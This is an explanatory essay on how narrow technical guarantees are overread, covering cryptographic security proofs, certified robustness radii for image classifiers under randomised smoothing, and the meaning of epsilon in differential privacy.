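# How narrow technical guarantees are overread in claims about AI safety

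## What a technical guarantee states and what it leaves out

A technical guarantee is a statement, either proved or established with a controlled statistical error rate, that a system has some property under stated conditions. AI has a growing number of these guarantees, including proofs that sufficiently small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer, bounds on how much one training record can influence a model, and limits on how often a detector mistakes human writing for a machine's. Each is narrow because of its conditions, called scope qualifiers, which specify where the guarantee holds, for whom, against whom and how strongly. People overread a guarantee when they take it to cover more than those conditions allow. This is easy to do because a guarantee still makes grammatical sense without its qualifiers and is often catchier that way.

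Bluetooth pairing is a simple example. Each device sends the other a point on a curve, given by two numbers, x and y, and both compute a secret key from the two points. Each then displays six digits derived from the exchange, and the owner presses OK if the displays match. In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for this procedure, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that Bluetooth pairing was secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann presented an attack that worked on every implementation. The mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes (2019) explain in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* that the proof treated each point as one indivisible object, so the six digits depended on all of it, but in real devices they depend on x alone. An intruder who sits between the devices can therefore replace y with zero and the displays will still match.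 One time in four, both devices then settle on a key of zero, which the intruder also knows. The phones ran a slightly different protocol from the one in the proof, which would have caught the substitution.

### The general form and its eight parts

Lindell's theorem and a watermark detector's error rate have little in common except their form. For a named system, under stated assumptions, a property holds for every case in a defined set, sometimes with a stated probability. In symbols:

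$$A \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every attacker } a \in K:\quad \Pr_{r \sim R}\big[P_\theta(S, x, a, r)\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $S$ is the system, $A$ the assumptions, $X$ the set of inputs or changes, $K$ the attackers allowed for, $P_\theta$ the property at strength $\theta$, and $R$ whatever the probability is taken over. In an outright proof, $\delta$ is zero and no probability is involved. In some statistical guarantees, $R$ includes the cases themselves, so the guarantee holds on average rather than for every case.

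Testing cannot establish that a property holds in every case. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains why for computer programs: a finite proof can cover infinitely many runs because it uses a universal quantifier, but no list of runs can. The proof still covers only the cases in $X$, the set it quantifies over, and it depends on conditions it does not establish, such as a sound proof checker.

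Eight parts of this form matter for the cases that follow. People drop each of them in ordinary life too.

1. The property. A record may show that a payment stayed within budget. As *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out, this does not establish that the service charged no additional fees, though "it can't overspend" is how a customer would put it.
2. The system covered. A crash-test rating belongs to the model that engineers crashed, and a seller quotes it for an older car with the same name. In AI the same slip leads from a method, meaning a published technique, to a deployment, the particular configured system that a company runs.
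3. The set of inputs or changes. A bridge with a posted limit of 20 tonnes becomes "a safe bridge", with no number in it.
4. The attacker's powers. A child-resistant cap defeats most small children. Call it childproof, and somebody leaves the bottle within reach of a ten-year-old. The stated list of what an attacker can know and do is the threat model.
5. The unit protected. US deposit insurance has a ceiling per depositor at each bank, so a saver who splits money among three savings accounts in one name at one bank has gained nothing.
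6. The strength parameter. Sun creams of factor 6 and factor 50 both "protect against the sun".
7. What any probability is averaged over. A test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, and a patient who tests positive hears that the result has a 1% chance of being wrong. If one person in a thousand has the disease, about ten healthy people test positive for every sick one.
8. The assumptions. A smoke alarm wakes the household, provided that somebody has changed the battery.

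The property being proved deserves particular suspicion, because no proof can show that it was the right property to choose. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), which proposes attaching checkable certificates to the actions of AI agents, warns that its certificates establish that an action met the encoded condition, but not whether that condition reflects anyone's safety or legal requirements.

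### Certified claims and empirical claims

The evidence needed to refute a claim also depends on the claim's form. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, separate two kinds of claim about classifiers under attack. A certified claim is that the classifier's answer for a single input stays the same under every change up to a stated size, called the certified radius. One change within that radius that flips the answer refutes the claim. An empirical claim reports how a defence performed in tests, for instance that a classifier kept 90% accuracy while an attack could shift each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. One more flipped image does not refute that claim, because 90% accuracy already allows for errors. The accuracy figure also doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack.

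Their experiment gives some idea of how much an average can hide. They deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, choosing ones likely to lie near the border between two classes. After training, they searched for small changes to these images that would restore the original label. On a network trained with attacked images to make it more robust, a conventional attack succeeded on 37% of the ordinary images that the network had classified correctly. The search succeeded on 91% of the mislabelled images whose false label the network had learned. The network's accuracy under attack on the standard test set was 51%, about two points higher than without the mislabelled images. Users would not meet a 91% failure rate, since the researchers picked those images for their fragility, but the standard score could not show that such images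 might exist.

The same search against two certified defences found no counterexample within any positive certified radius. But under one defence, randomised smoothing, the average radius was 0.449 on ordinary images and 0.061 on planted ones. Under the other, about 4.6% of the planted images had a radius of zero, and so had no guarantee. The term "certified" fits a classifier together with one input and one radius much better than it fits the classifier alone.

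A counterexample may expose a false assumption rather than a mistake in the proof. Jung and Szyller, for example, cite earlier work in which attackers could exploit numerical errors to violate certificates. If a certificate holds only with high probability, as under randomised smoothing, a single violation may be an exception it allows. Similarly, a detector with a statistical guarantee that it wrongly flags at most 1% of human texts can flag an innocent student's essay without breaking that guarantee. Disproving the guarantee would require counting errors over many texts of the kind it covers.

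### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers have already had a long and bad-tempered argument about how much technical guarantees show. Many of their schemes come with a security reduction, a proof that anyone able to break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. This is usually called "provable security". Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style often has limited relevance to real systems and leads to misleading papers. Their article went online in January 2006, and later that year Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called its claims "utterly wrong". Koblitz (2007) then brought the dispute to a general mathematical readership with *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography*, published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*.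 The replies included the phrases "slander" and "snobbery at its purest", and Koblitz posted a selection of them on the article's web page.

The two camps hardly differed, though, about the phrase "provable security" itself. Goldreich also thought it inappropriate. He argued that a researcher has either established that a scheme is secure or should call its security a conjecture, so "provable" adds nothing and can only confuse. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, find the phrase ambiguous because "security" can mean either a property that can be proved mathematically or the avoidance of harm in the world, which nobody can prove.

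Goldreich objected to blaming proofs for the faults of definitions. Suppose a designer defines a secure cipher as one from which no eavesdropper can recover the secret key. A cipher that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets this definition, even though any eavesdropper can read the message.

In *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård defends provable security but lists ways its name misleads. The hard problem may turn out to be easy, since nobody knows how to prove such problems hard in the required sense. Assuming the problem is hard may be so similar to assuming the scheme is secure that the theorem amounts to "secure if secure". Attackers may use methods the model omits, such as measuring radiation from the equipment. The reduction may also be loose. Suppose that an attack taking time $T$ yields a solution to the hard problem in time $f(T)$, and that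 the problem takes at least $2^{80}$ steps. If $f(T)=T$, the attack also needs at least $2^{80}$ steps. If $f(T)=T^2$, the theorem guarantees only that the attack needs at least $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion, which a laptop can perform within an hour.

Damgård thinks even a loose reduction is useful because it rules out attacks that bypass the underlying problem. Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older standard for RSA encryption by exploiting a flaw in its design, without making any progress on the RSA problem itself. Any reduction to that problem, tight or loose, would have ruled out the attack. Barak (2007), in a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, also wanted more precision rather than fewer proofs. Barak asked three questions about any theorem: what exactly it states, whether there is reason to believe its premises, and whether the proof is correct. Barak thought the inherent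 difficulty of cryptography lay in the first question, understanding what the theorem means.

By 2019 the critics Koblitz and Menezes had moved some way towards this view. They granted that proofs impose discipline and exclude whole categories of attack, and they borrowed the phrase "snobbery at its purest" to describe rejecting proofs altogether. They also added a fifth stage, interpretation, after the protocol description, definitions, assumptions and proof. At this stage, the assurance given to practitioners should match exactly what the theorem covers.

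The history of SSL/TLS, the protocols that encrypt web traffic, shows that even experts can overread a security proof. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved a result about how these protocols combine encryption with authentication, and wrote in the abstract that current implementations were safe. His proof had left out padding, the filler that real systems add to messages. Two years later, four researchers recovered parts of encrypted messages by observing how a recipient rejected bad padding. Engineers then changed the protocol, and a 2011 proof covered padding on the condition that a failed decryption never reveals its cause. In 2013 another team used tiny timing differences to learn the cause. Neither attack refuted a theorem, because each used a capability outside the proof's threat model.

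The unit that the guarantee protects was also omitted. Classic definitions of security covered a single user. If an attacker has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of compromising any one user, the attacker often has a chance of about $n\varepsilon$ of compromising at least one of $n$ users, for roughly the same effort.

### How much the assumptions and parameters carry

In *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) extend the argument from cryptography to computing in general. They argue that the details non-specialists skip can determine how a technology affects people. These details are the simplified models that researchers adopt because the mathematics is otherwise too hard, the technical statements that experts believe without proof, and the numbers that somebody has to choose.

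SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, had reached the fourth round of the US government's standards competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its proposed parameters within a day on a laptop. Further work soon cut the time to under an hour. The failed assumption in that case was mathematical, but a guarantee can just as easily depend on a physical assumption that turns out to be false. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, control software acted on incorrect sensor readings. Judson and Feigenbaum distinguish such assumptions from the assumption that a model poses the right problem. A guarantee can fail if either kind of assumption is false, and checking a sensor will not reveal whether engineers specified the right behaviour.

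A system whose guarantee depends on parameters can work exactly as proved and still protect nobody if the parameters are too weak. In the 1990s the US government allowed the export of theoretically sound encryption only with keys short enough to break. Much of the controversy over privacy in the 2020 US census was about the privacy budget (epsilon) of 19.61, which bounds how much one person's record can change the odds of any published result. Judson and Feigenbaum write of a "pretense of formalism", in which a Greek letter in a formula seems to have a correct value when choosing that value may be a social decision between privacy and accuracy.

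They argue from selected cases, many of them cryptographic, and do not measure how often such details are decisive. Still, one of their examples is enough to show that a detail can be. An algorithm by Elisa Celis and colleagues produces rankings that are "fair" in the sense that the number of people from a given group among the first $k$ results stays between a lower and an upper bound. The algorithm does guarantee this, but someone has to choose the bounds. If they are zero and $k$, every possible ranking complies, including one that puts the whole group last.

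## Certified robustness radii for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "school bus". Good classifiers correctly label most photographs, but an attacker can usually fool them with changes too faint for a person to notice. A photograph altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defences since the early 2010s, and stronger attacks have defeated most of them. A certified defence, however, comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the label.

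A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). On a scale from 0 to 1, a black pixel is three zeros and a white pixel is three ones. The size of a change $\delta$ to the photograph is usually measured by its Euclidean or $\ell_2$ length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number.

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}$$

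The certified radius $R$ of an image is a distance of this kind.

### Randomised smoothing, step by step

For large networks, most such certificates come from randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a "smoothed" one. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first used it as a certified defence, borrowing inequalities from differential privacy. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then derived the largest radius that the method can justify.

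1. Add noise. Make many copies of the image and add a random number to every colour value in every copy, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Take a vote. The base classifier labels each copy, and the most common label is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. Bound the winner's share. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winner and 100,000 fresh ones to calculate $p_A$, a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy that label. The upper bound for any other label, $p_B$, is then at most $1-p_A$. They allowed a 0.1% chance that sampling luck would produce a false certificate.
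4. Compute the radius:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$. If $p_A$ is one half or less, the program abstains.

The proof works because moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most votes, given only $p_A$. It is one whose border between two labels is flat and at right angles to the move. Even then the winner keeps a share of

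$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $p_B=1-p_A$, that limit is exactly $R$. The argument assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to networks far too large for anyone to analyse directly.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If a company certifies a smoothed classifier but ships the base network alone because it is faster, the certificate doesn't cover what it shipped. The time saved can make this tempting. In 2019, certifying one image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds, while a quick prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

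The theorem also concerns the exact vote over all possible noise, whereas the program estimates that vote from a sample. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the radius can bring the vote close to a tie, which makes the program keep abstaining. The theorem still holds because the winning label has not changed, but a car that needs to read a road sign gets no answer.

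### What a radius of 1.16 covers

Suppose that $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$. Then

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\left(2.326+2.326\right)\approx 1.16$$

Turning a single pixel from black to white changes each of its three color values by 1, so the distance is $\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$, and the certificate does not cover the change. It covers turning the black pixel pure red, at a distance of 1, but not yellow, at $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$. To cover the change to white at the same noise level, $p_A$ would have to be about 0.9997.

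Even the original paper is easy to misread on this point. One caption illustrates a radius of 1.0 as a change of 255 to one pixel, the full range in the usual 8-bit units, or a change of 8 to each of 1,000 pixels. This is correct if only one of each pixel's three colour values changes. A reader might think the radius covers a black pixel turning white, but that changes all three values by 255 and falls outside it.

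Very faint changes can also fall outside the certified radius. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Brightening each by one step out of 255, which nobody would see, moves the image a distance of 1.52. The classifier would very probably give the brighter image the same label, but a certificate with a smaller radius does not prove it.

Moving an image produces a much larger distance. If a picture is black on the left and white on the right, with a sharp vertical edge between them, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels from black to white or the reverse, a distance of about 25.9. A small rotation has a similar effect wherever a photograph contains sharp edges. Patches also produce large distances. A faint sticker, 20 pixels square, that changes each number under it by a tenth of the range puts the image 3.46 away from the original, and a white sticker of the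 same size on a black surface puts it 34.6 away.

In *Position* (2025), an article on why certified robustness does not yet amount to security, Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn that certificates based on such distances are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. Researchers have built other certificates for these. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists smoothing methods for rotation, translation and more general changes of meaning. Each needs its own proof, and an $\ell_2$ certificate does not imply the others.

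The choice of distance causes a similar problem. Many attacks limit the largest change to any one number in the image, measured by $\ell_\infty$, but set no separate limit on the total change. Cullen and colleagues prove that in an image of $d$ numbers, an $\ell_2$ radius of $r$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $r/\sqrt{d}$. For the radius of 1.16, that is about three quarters of one brightness step. An attack that can change every number by 4/255, a common setting in tests, can reach an $\ell_2$ distance of 6.1.

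### How many images get a certificate

The standard score is certified accuracy at radius $r$, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3, measured on 500 images. This was a considerable achievement at the time, since no other certified method worked on ImageNet and random guessing would score 0.1%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% for the classifier that scored best at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one that scored best at radius 3, because large radii need heavy noise, which obscures the object in the image as well as the attack.

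Newer methods use a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures by removing noise, to clean up the noisy copies before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also trains the classifier on the diffusion model's worst mistakes. It reports state-of-the-art certified accuracy on ImageNet at all six radii tested, including 64% at radius 1. The test used only 100 images, so sampling error alone is about nine points either way.

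*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead picks a noise level for each image, and its experiments show why a single level is a poor compromise. With $\sigma=0.5$, an existing classifier had a certified accuracy of 52.4% at radius 1 and zero at radius 2, compared with 37.4% and 24.0% with $\sigma=1$. The zero reflects a limit of the certificate, since these tests used 10,000 noisy copies per image, and at $\sigma=0.5$ even a unanimous vote can certify a radius of only about 1.6.

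A rival approach builds the network so that its outputs provably cannot change faster than a known rate, the Lipschitz constant, and divides the winning label's lead by that rate to get a certified radius. It uses no noise or voting, and its certificates don't carry the 0.1% chance of error. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach up to networks with one to two billion parameters. Its best certified accuracy at radius 1 was 22.4%, with an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%. A separately trained model reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at the much smaller radius of 36/255, or 0.14.

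| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, fine-tuned | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | – |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |
| Hu and colleagues | – | 22.4 | – | – |

In the best smoothing result, about a third of the images are either wrongly labelled or lack a large enough certificate, even at a radius too small to cover one pixel changing from black to white. A radius of 3 would cover two such changes, and 29% of images are certified at that radius in the same result.

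Scores from different papers also may not be comparable, because the papers may measure the radius differently. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes an earlier method that certifies 59.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_1$ radius of 1, while *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* reports 46.6% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1. The $\ell_1$ distance adds up the changes without squaring them, so the white pixel now counts as a change of 3. The 59.4% score is higher but comes with a weaker guarantee, because every change within an $\ell_1$ radius of 1 is also within an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, but the reverse is false.

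A low certified accuracy does not show that a classifier is fragile, since the proof may be loose and guarantee less robustness than the classifier has. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compared two smoothed classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10. Their prediction accuracies were nearly identical, at 81.57% and 81.14%, but at a radius of 0.05 their certified accuracies were 75.75% and 51.65%. The paper attributes the gap to a tighter certificate for the first classifier.

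### A certificate for the wrong answer

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certified radius is the distance to the nearest change of class, although researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two distances are the same only if the image is clean and the classifier labels it correctly. If an attacker has already altered the image, the classifier may be giving it a wrong label, and the certificate then measures how much the image would have to change to get a different label, which may be the correct one.

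The difference between a stable prediction and a correct one hardly matters in an experiment, because the test set comes with true labels and certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. When a classifier is deployed, there are no true labels to check its predictions against.

Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives one particular label with probability 0.75, so that label always wins the vote. At $\sigma=0.5$ the formula gives every image a radius of 0.34. If the label is "cat", a photograph of a lorry is certified as a cat. The certificate is valid because no change to the photograph would change the winning label.

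*Revisiting Certified Defense* also points out that a constant classifier certifies all its correct answers at every radius, and therefore recommends reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy. This works well on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, because a constant classifier gets only 10% of the images right. It works less well when one class dominates. If 95% of the scans in a hospital's test set are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" scores 95% on both measures, and only a count of the missed illnesses will reveal the failure.

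Attackers can deliberately alter an image so that a certified defence gives it a wrong label with a certificate. An early demonstration, *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), used large but visually subtle changes to obtain wrong labels with large certified radii. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, showed that small changes can work too. On ImageNet, they found imperceptibly altered images to which certified defences gave a wrong label and a larger certified radius than the true class had received. The defences they bypassed included DensePure, one of the strongest.

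*Breaking certified defenses* acknowledged that none of this refutes a theorem. If the original photograph has a valid radius $R$, an altered version with a different label must lie at least $R$ away, outside the region that the certificate covered. The altered version gets its own certificate, which is about its own neighbours. The result does show that a change can leave the certified region and still be invisible. Whoever receives the altered photograph has never seen the original, so they cannot measure its distance from the original.

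A large radius is therefore not a reliable sign that an image is unaltered. Cullen and colleagues thought that altered images might tend to have smaller radii, because they often lie near a border between classes, but stressed that no theory supports this. In their view, the only dependable signal a user can currently get from certification is the absence of a certificate.

### Proofs in exact arithmetic, networks in rounded arithmetic

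Proofs about networks usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. Adding 0.3 to a hundred million in this format and then subtracting the hundred million gives 0.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) showed that rounding can invalidate certificates. Its search found misclassified inputs inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and verified neural networks. Unlike a ghost certificate, each is a real counterexample to the guarantee as a user would understand it. The paper proposed calculating with intervals whose ends are rounded outwards, so that the true value always lies between them.

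How much this matters in practice depends on who supplied the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and whose code is formally proved correct. The proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. On three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between roughly 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people had used to evaluate these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search of the certified test images found none.

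Murray then let the attacker choose the network's weights, as can happen when someone downloads a network from a stranger and runs a certifier on it. The tampering cancels out in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't change the exact-arithmetic certificates, but it causes large rounding errors on a real machine. It lowered the accuracy of a network for recognising handwritten digits only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, or 0.25%, Murray found an image within the radius that the network labelled differently. The share was 2.5% for a network trained on pictures of clothing and 7.9% for one trained on CIFAR-10. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss counterexamples.

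The fault can be fixed. Murray's own certifier bounds the rounding error separately and rejects every certificate that the search had refuted. It loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network in higher precision before deployment recovers most of the loss. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind the certifier, but Murray makes clear that the Python program issuing the certificates has not been checked this way.

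### The case for certificates

Defenders of certificates start with how the alternatives have fared. Cohen and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers publish a defence, others break it with a stronger attack, and somebody patches the defence. Testing can show only that particular attacks failed. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the radius. Damgård made much the same case for loose security reductions in cryptography.

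Cullen and colleagues accept that a deployer who knows attackers will keep to the certified distance measure and radius can rely on the label not changing. The disagreement is about whether anything holds real attackers to that limit. Someone who uploads a photograph to a content filter can alter it as much as they like. Attackers often need the picture to look normal to a person, so a certificate would constrain them if its radius were large enough that any change beyond it was obvious. Current radii on ImageNet are too small for that, as the ghost certificates show.

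Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certificates may reduce security. An attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples, a problem the group had studied in earlier work. Certificates can also create "security theater", in that a deployer who believes a model is certifiably robust may drop other precautions. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence about what deployers do, and they call for research on how the wording affects users' expectations. They accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but think the language of guarantees will often cancel the benefit.

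Their recommendations are mostly practical:

- Show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, and treat them as one input to a wider assessment of risk.
- Report memory, computing time and how far the work can run in parallel, so that users can compare methods. An existing competition for network verifiers already does some of this, but it leaves out randomised smoothing.
- Test on data that resemble the intended use, and explain what a radius means there. In one collection every image may lie within a distance of 2 of the next, and in another none may.
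- Choose the distance measure to fit the expected attack, and develop certificates for systems other than classifiers.
- Write open code that others can audit, as the OpenDP project does for differential privacy.

They also want anyone who presents a certificate to state its threat model, its radius and the kind of data on which it was tested. Instead of "certifiably robust", such a claim would read: "For 64 of 100 ImageNet photographs, the label was correct and no change of $\ell_2$ length below 1 can alter it, with a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate."

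### Certificates for language models

Randomised smoothing adds noise to numerical inputs and takes a vote over a fixed set of labels. Text has no obvious equivalent of either. For text classifiers, researchers have replaced $\ell_2$ distance with edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. A spam filter certified for three character edits would classify a message the same way if a spammer misspelled three letters. The same message in different words is usually dozens of edits away, so the certificate does not cover it.

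Generated answers are even harder to certify because, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes, smoothing was designed for classification. One workaround is to have a second program sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and to certify the class. The certificate then covers whatever class the second program assigns, even if it is wrong.

Some certificates for language models have little to do with language. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a language model to detect network attacks and adds noise to selected features of the traffic. The certificate guarantees that small $\ell_2$ changes to those features won't change the verdict, which has no bearing on how a chatbot responds to a cleverly worded request. In the paper's tests, the detector also withstood more attacks limited by $\ell_\infty$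 distance than its certified accuracy would suggest. The paper describes this result as a consistency check, not a replacement for the formal guarantee.

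## Differential privacy and the size of epsilon

Differential privacy, which was the source of the first proofs for randomised smoothing, adds noise so that changing one person's data hardly affects what an organisation publishes. A hospital might use it to release statistics about patients, or a phone maker to learn which words people type. The privacy budget, epsilon (ε), limits how much difference one person's data can make. The definition allows any budget, however large, so saying that a product "uses differential privacy" means almost nothing without the value of epsilon.

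### The definition, and a survey with coins

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one record. A procedure $M$ that involves some randomness is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

If $\delta$ is zero, no output can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with one dataset as with its neighbour.

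Randomised response, a survey method from 1965, is the simplest example. A researcher asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Cheats say "yes" three times in four and honest taxpayers one time in four. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $\varepsilon=\ln 3\approx 1.1$. No single "yes" proves that the person cheated, but the researcher can still estimate how many people did. If 35% of people say "yes", about 20% have cheated.

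A biased coin gives other values of $\varepsilon$. The respondent tells the truth with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and lies otherwise. At $\varepsilon=8$, the respondent tells the truth 99.97% of the time. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) points out that this amounts to no protection.

The $\delta$ is an extra allowance that must be tiny. A procedure that publishes each person's complete record with probability $\delta$, and otherwise reveals nothing about them, satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon=0$. With a million people and $\delta=1/1000$, it would publish about a thousand complete records. The usual advice is therefore to keep $\delta$ far below one divided by the number of records.

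### What an observer can learn

Suppose an observer wants to tell apart two neighbouring datasets, such as one in which a particular person cheated and one in which they didn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the observer's odds by the ratio of the output's probabilities under the two datasets. When $\delta=0$, that ratio is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | An observer who starts at 50% ends at most at | An observer who starts at one in a million ends at most at |
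|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 7.4 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 99.9999% | 55% |

The privacy guarantee weakens exponentially as the budget grows, so a budget of 14 gives a far weaker guarantee than a budget of 8. *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*, shows that at $\varepsilon=7$, an attacker's suspicion can rise from 10% to more than 99%.

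These are worst-case bounds, and nobody has measured leaks of this size. Randomised response reaches its bound exactly, but a more complicated system may leak far less than its budget allows, either because its most revealing output is very rare or because the mathematics overestimates the leak. The definition also allows for an observer who already knows every record but one, and few real observers know that much.

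The bound also depends on what "differ in one record" means. In the survey, one answer replaces another. Many definitions instead add or remove a record, so $\varepsilon$ limits what an observer can learn about whether a person is in the data. Changing a value in that person's record can then take two steps, removing the record and adding it back with the other value. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) show in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* that the observer's odds on a fact about that person can therefore grow by a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=1$, the observer who started at 50% could reach 88% instead of 73%.

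A large budget can seem more reasonable when there are many possible answers. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the example of a phone that reports one of 3,790 emoji. With some probability it reports the correct one, and otherwise it picks another at random. At $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, the report is wrong 99.92% of the time. For it to be correct 75% of the time, as in the coin survey, the budget has to be about 9.3. This is a fair argument for a large budget if the observer starts with no idea which emoji the person used. But if the observer has already narrowed the choice to two, a report of either one at this budget favors it over the other by more than 11,000 to one.

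### Why budgets add up

Each release of data uses some privacy budget. If two procedures with budgets $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ use the same person's data, their combined budget is at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. Researchers call this composition.

Suppose a phone answers the same yes-or-no question every day for ten days, with fresh randomness each time and $\varepsilon=1$. Each "yes" multiplies an observer's odds that the true answer is yes by $e$, about 2.7, and each "no" divides them by $e$. Ten identical answers, which occur only about 4% of the time, would shift the odds by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, the limit that composition gives. But seven true answers and three false ones, a common result, still shift the odds by a factor of $e^4$, which raises an observer's confidence in the true answer from 50% to 98%.

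A daily budget is therefore very different from a lifetime one, since $\varepsilon=1$ a day adds up to 365 over a year. Training a neural network raises the same problem because it uses the same records repeatedly. The moments accountant, a method from 2016, tracks the total more tightly than simple addition, and Blanco-Justicia and colleagues credit it with bringing these budgets down to single digits.

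### What the definition never promised

Differential privacy compares what happens if someone's record is in the data with what happens if it is not. It offers no protection against conclusions that the data would support with or without that record. A medical study may find that smokers are likely to develop some disease, and an insurer may then charge a smoker more, whether or not that smoker took part. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014) write in *Differential Privacy* that researchers running such a study can't promise participants that their premiums will stay the same, only that taking part makes a rise at most slightly more likely.

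Whether an increase in risk is "slight" also depends on the starting risk. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, a risk of one in a million can rise to at most about 1.1 in a million, but a risk of 20% can rise to about 22%.

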